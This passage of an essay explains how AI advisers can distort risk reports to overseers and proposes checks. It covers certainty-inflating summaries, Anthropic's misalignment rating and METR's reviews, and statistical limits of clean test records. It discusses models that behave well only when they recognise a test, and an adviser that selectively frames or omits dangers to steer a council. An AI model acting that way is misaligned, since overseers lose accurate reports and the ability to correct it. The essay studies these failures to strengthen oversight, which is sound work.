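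These rates are rough because a rule-based program produced the labels, and reviewers found 82 per cent of a sample correct. More than a third of the labelled statements were confident denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so the rates do not describe hedges alone. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a statement was, it chose the correct level out of five 78 per cent of the time. The model could often recognise a caveat that it would drop when summarising, so a separate check after the summary might catch many of these omissions.

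Newer and larger models have the same problem. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A second model judged whether the certainty had changed, and it agreed with the average human judgement more closely than a typical human reader did. Depending on the model and task, 12.5 to 75 per cent of rewrites changed the certainty, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56 per cent of cases and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75 per cent.

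Repeated paraphrasing can make this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of the medical sentences in 20 per cent of cases after one paraphrase and in 40 per cent after five. A warning summarised by a department's AI, then a ministry's, then a minister's could become firmer each time or lose its conditions. Telling models to preserve certainty, along with two other instructions, reduced changes in certainty in the news task from 64 to 42 per cent, with increases and decreases then about equally common. In whole medical reports, certainty changed in only 2 to 5 per cent of sentences, though Belem and colleagues validated that measurement less thoroughly.

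Leaving a rare disaster out of a summary is worse than stating it too firmly. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements in 147 AI summaries of patient charts. Omissions are also harder to detect, because a checker can compare each sentence of a summary with the source, but an omission leaves no sentence to compare. The method in *OmitEHR* learns what matters from clinicians' past summaries. This makes sense for common conditions, but the detector could learn to overlook a danger that those clinicians seldom mentioned. *CARE* (2026) presents a similar safety layer that flags unsupported sentences and possible omissions for a person to review.

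The important items in a forecast are few and known in advance, so an ordinary program can copy them into a fixed block of text. The block contains the worst case, its probability and a list of what the forecasting model omits. The language model writes the surrounding text but cannot edit the block, and every later summary must include it.

### A safety rating of one word

AI companies face the same problem when they report on their own systems. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on catastrophic risks as of 15 July. One of these was misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's earlier wording was "very low but not negligible".

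The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its overall rating of "low" on eight main claims. Two of these are that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reader who is told only the overall rating cannot tell how much of it depends on the models' good behaviour and how much on the safeguards. "Low" also has no fixed numerical meaning. ERCOT, for example, uses it for a risk of up to 10 per cent.

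The evaluation group METR then reviewed the rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

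The reason for a low risk rating matters more to an overseer than the rating itself. A rating based on working safeguards may still hold for the next model, but one based on the current models' limited capabilities could become wrong with the next release. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that its models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, which would undermine METR's main reason for agreeing.

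A risk rating can also stay the same while the evidence behind it changes. Anthropic again rated the risk from AI that automates AI research as "low". But in the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger described the company as noticeably less convinced of this than before. METR agreed with the "low" rating in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

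A more useful rating would use four sentences to give a probability range and the period it covers, the harm in question, the main reason for the estimate, and the event that would make it out of date. The third and fourth might read: "We rate this risk low mainly because the model cannot yet carry out long projects unaided. This rating will no longer apply if that changes." The range would be a rough judgement, but the overseer would know when to ask for a new rating.

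### What a clean test record allows

Developers often support a safety rating with tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent test. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The statistical *rule of three* gives an upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, and the best estimate may be much lower.

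| Tests without a failure | Failure rate the record still allows | Failures this would mean in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 |

By the same rule, if the town's levee has held for 50 seasons, its break rate could still be about 6 per cent per season, six times the simulated rate.

The limit is too low if the testers miss some failures. If they notice only half, the limit rises from 3/n to 6/n, so they need twice as many tests for the same assurance. The rule also assumes that tests resemble real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of them, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An adviser that reports no failures should therefore give the number of tests, the limit of 3/n and how real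 use differs from the tests.

This method is impractical for very rare failures, because showing that a failure rate is below 1 in a billion would take 3 billion tests without a failure. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of such failures from a model's internal structure, without first finding an input that causes one. In its example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, the estimate is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

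That figure depends on the features being independent, so a common cause, like the freeze in Texas, could make the true probability far higher. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its methods had not yet beaten random sampling with importance weights, the method Brenner and Amin used for costly scenarios.

### Alarm fatigue

An overseer who receives too many warnings may stop reading them. Hospitals call this *alarm fatigue*. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five intensive care units over 31 days. Nurses heard 187 alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that the researchers checked, 89 per cent were false.

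Even honest warnings about rare events will usually look like false alarms. Suppose an adviser sends 300 warnings a year, each about a different risk with a 1 per cent chance. Even if every probability is correct, about 297 of the events will not happen. The overseer should therefore group the warnings by stated probability and check whether about three of these 300 events occur. If the probabilities were correct, a year with none would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so such a year would be some evidence that the adviser exaggerates. The language models that overestimated rare events in simulated cities would soon fail this check.

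Including the probability can also help. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference to whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and make better decisions.

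The adviser can save interruptions for risks that call for action. A warning is worth sending if the probability of the outcome times the avoidable loss exceeds the cost of responding. If moving families out of the lowest streets costs 200,000 dollars and would avoid 20 million dollars in harm in a flood, the adviser should interrupt the council when the chance of a flood passes 1 per cent. Smaller risks can go into a regular report, where the council can look them up without responding to each one.

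### Long lists and false precision

Someone can always think of another possible disaster, so a report needs a rule for which ones to include. One option is to group disasters by cause and list the groups that contribute most to the expected loss. Suppose levee breaks cost a town an average of 5 million dollars per season, chemical spills 0.4 million, bridge collapses 0.2 million and 40 other risks 0.3 million together. The first two make up 92 per cent of the total. The report can describe those two and give the combined probability and cost of the rest in one line.

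As an exception to this rule, a disaster that would bankrupt the town should stay on the list even if it adds little to the average, unless its combined probability is below the council's cut-off. The council can check the grouping by asking for the full list once a year and examining a few entries from the last line.

Critics might also object that a figure such as 1 per cent looks more exact than the evidence allows. The adviser can give a range and say whether each number is a count from a simulation, the output of a formula or someone's judgement. The overseer can then check whether the decision changes within that range. Over 50 seasons, reinforcing the levee pays for itself if the chance of a break exceeds 20/(499 × 50), or about 0.08 per cent per season, so it is worthwhile at both 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. If a range included 0.08 per cent, the council would have a reason to pay for a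 better estimate.

Asking the same AI system again is a weak check on precision. GPT-5.4 gave perfectly consistent descriptions of how certain a forecast was, but the descriptions were poor.

### An adviser that chooses which tail to show

An adviser can steer a decision without stating anything false. Suppose the council can afford either a higher levee or larger storm drains. An adviser that favours the levee could describe a levee break in vivid detail and mention flooded streets only in a table. One that favours the drains could do the reverse. This could happen by design, or because training had rewarded the adviser for reports that led to approval.

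The council can make selective reporting harder by fixing the format before the adviser sees the forecast. For every option, including doing nothing, the adviser would report exceedance probabilities for the same thresholds, expected shortfall calculated the same way, and one worst plausible case. The council could also have a program pick the examples at random from the worst 1 per cent of seasons, so that the adviser cannot choose the most persuasive ones.

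It may also help to ask the adviser for probabilities before telling it which outcome the council fears. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave three language models simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. When the prompt described one answer as high-risk, all three models adjusted their choices accordingly. That is sensible when a system makes the decision itself, but a similar adjustment could slant the probabilities it reports to an overseer. The experiment did not test this, because it measured only choices.

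The strongest check is to let overseers query the full distribution. The forecaster stores all 1,000 seasons, with their causes and costs, before the adviser writes anything. A council member can then ask how many of the seasons costing more than 100 million involve the river, or how much of the tail would remain if the town built the drains. A small program calculates the answer by adding up the probabilities of the matching seasons, without going through the adviser.

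Outside reviewers can examine the full evidence for people who lack the time or the right to see it, but the organisation under review may limit what they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table shows readers where they are relying on the reviewer's word.

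Querying the file cannot reveal a disaster that is not in it. If the adviser also produced the simulation, it could have left out a danger, by mistake or deliberately. The council would then need a second forecast from a different model or team. It should compare the worst 1 per cent of outcomes in the two forecasts, because their averages could agree even if only one includes the flood.
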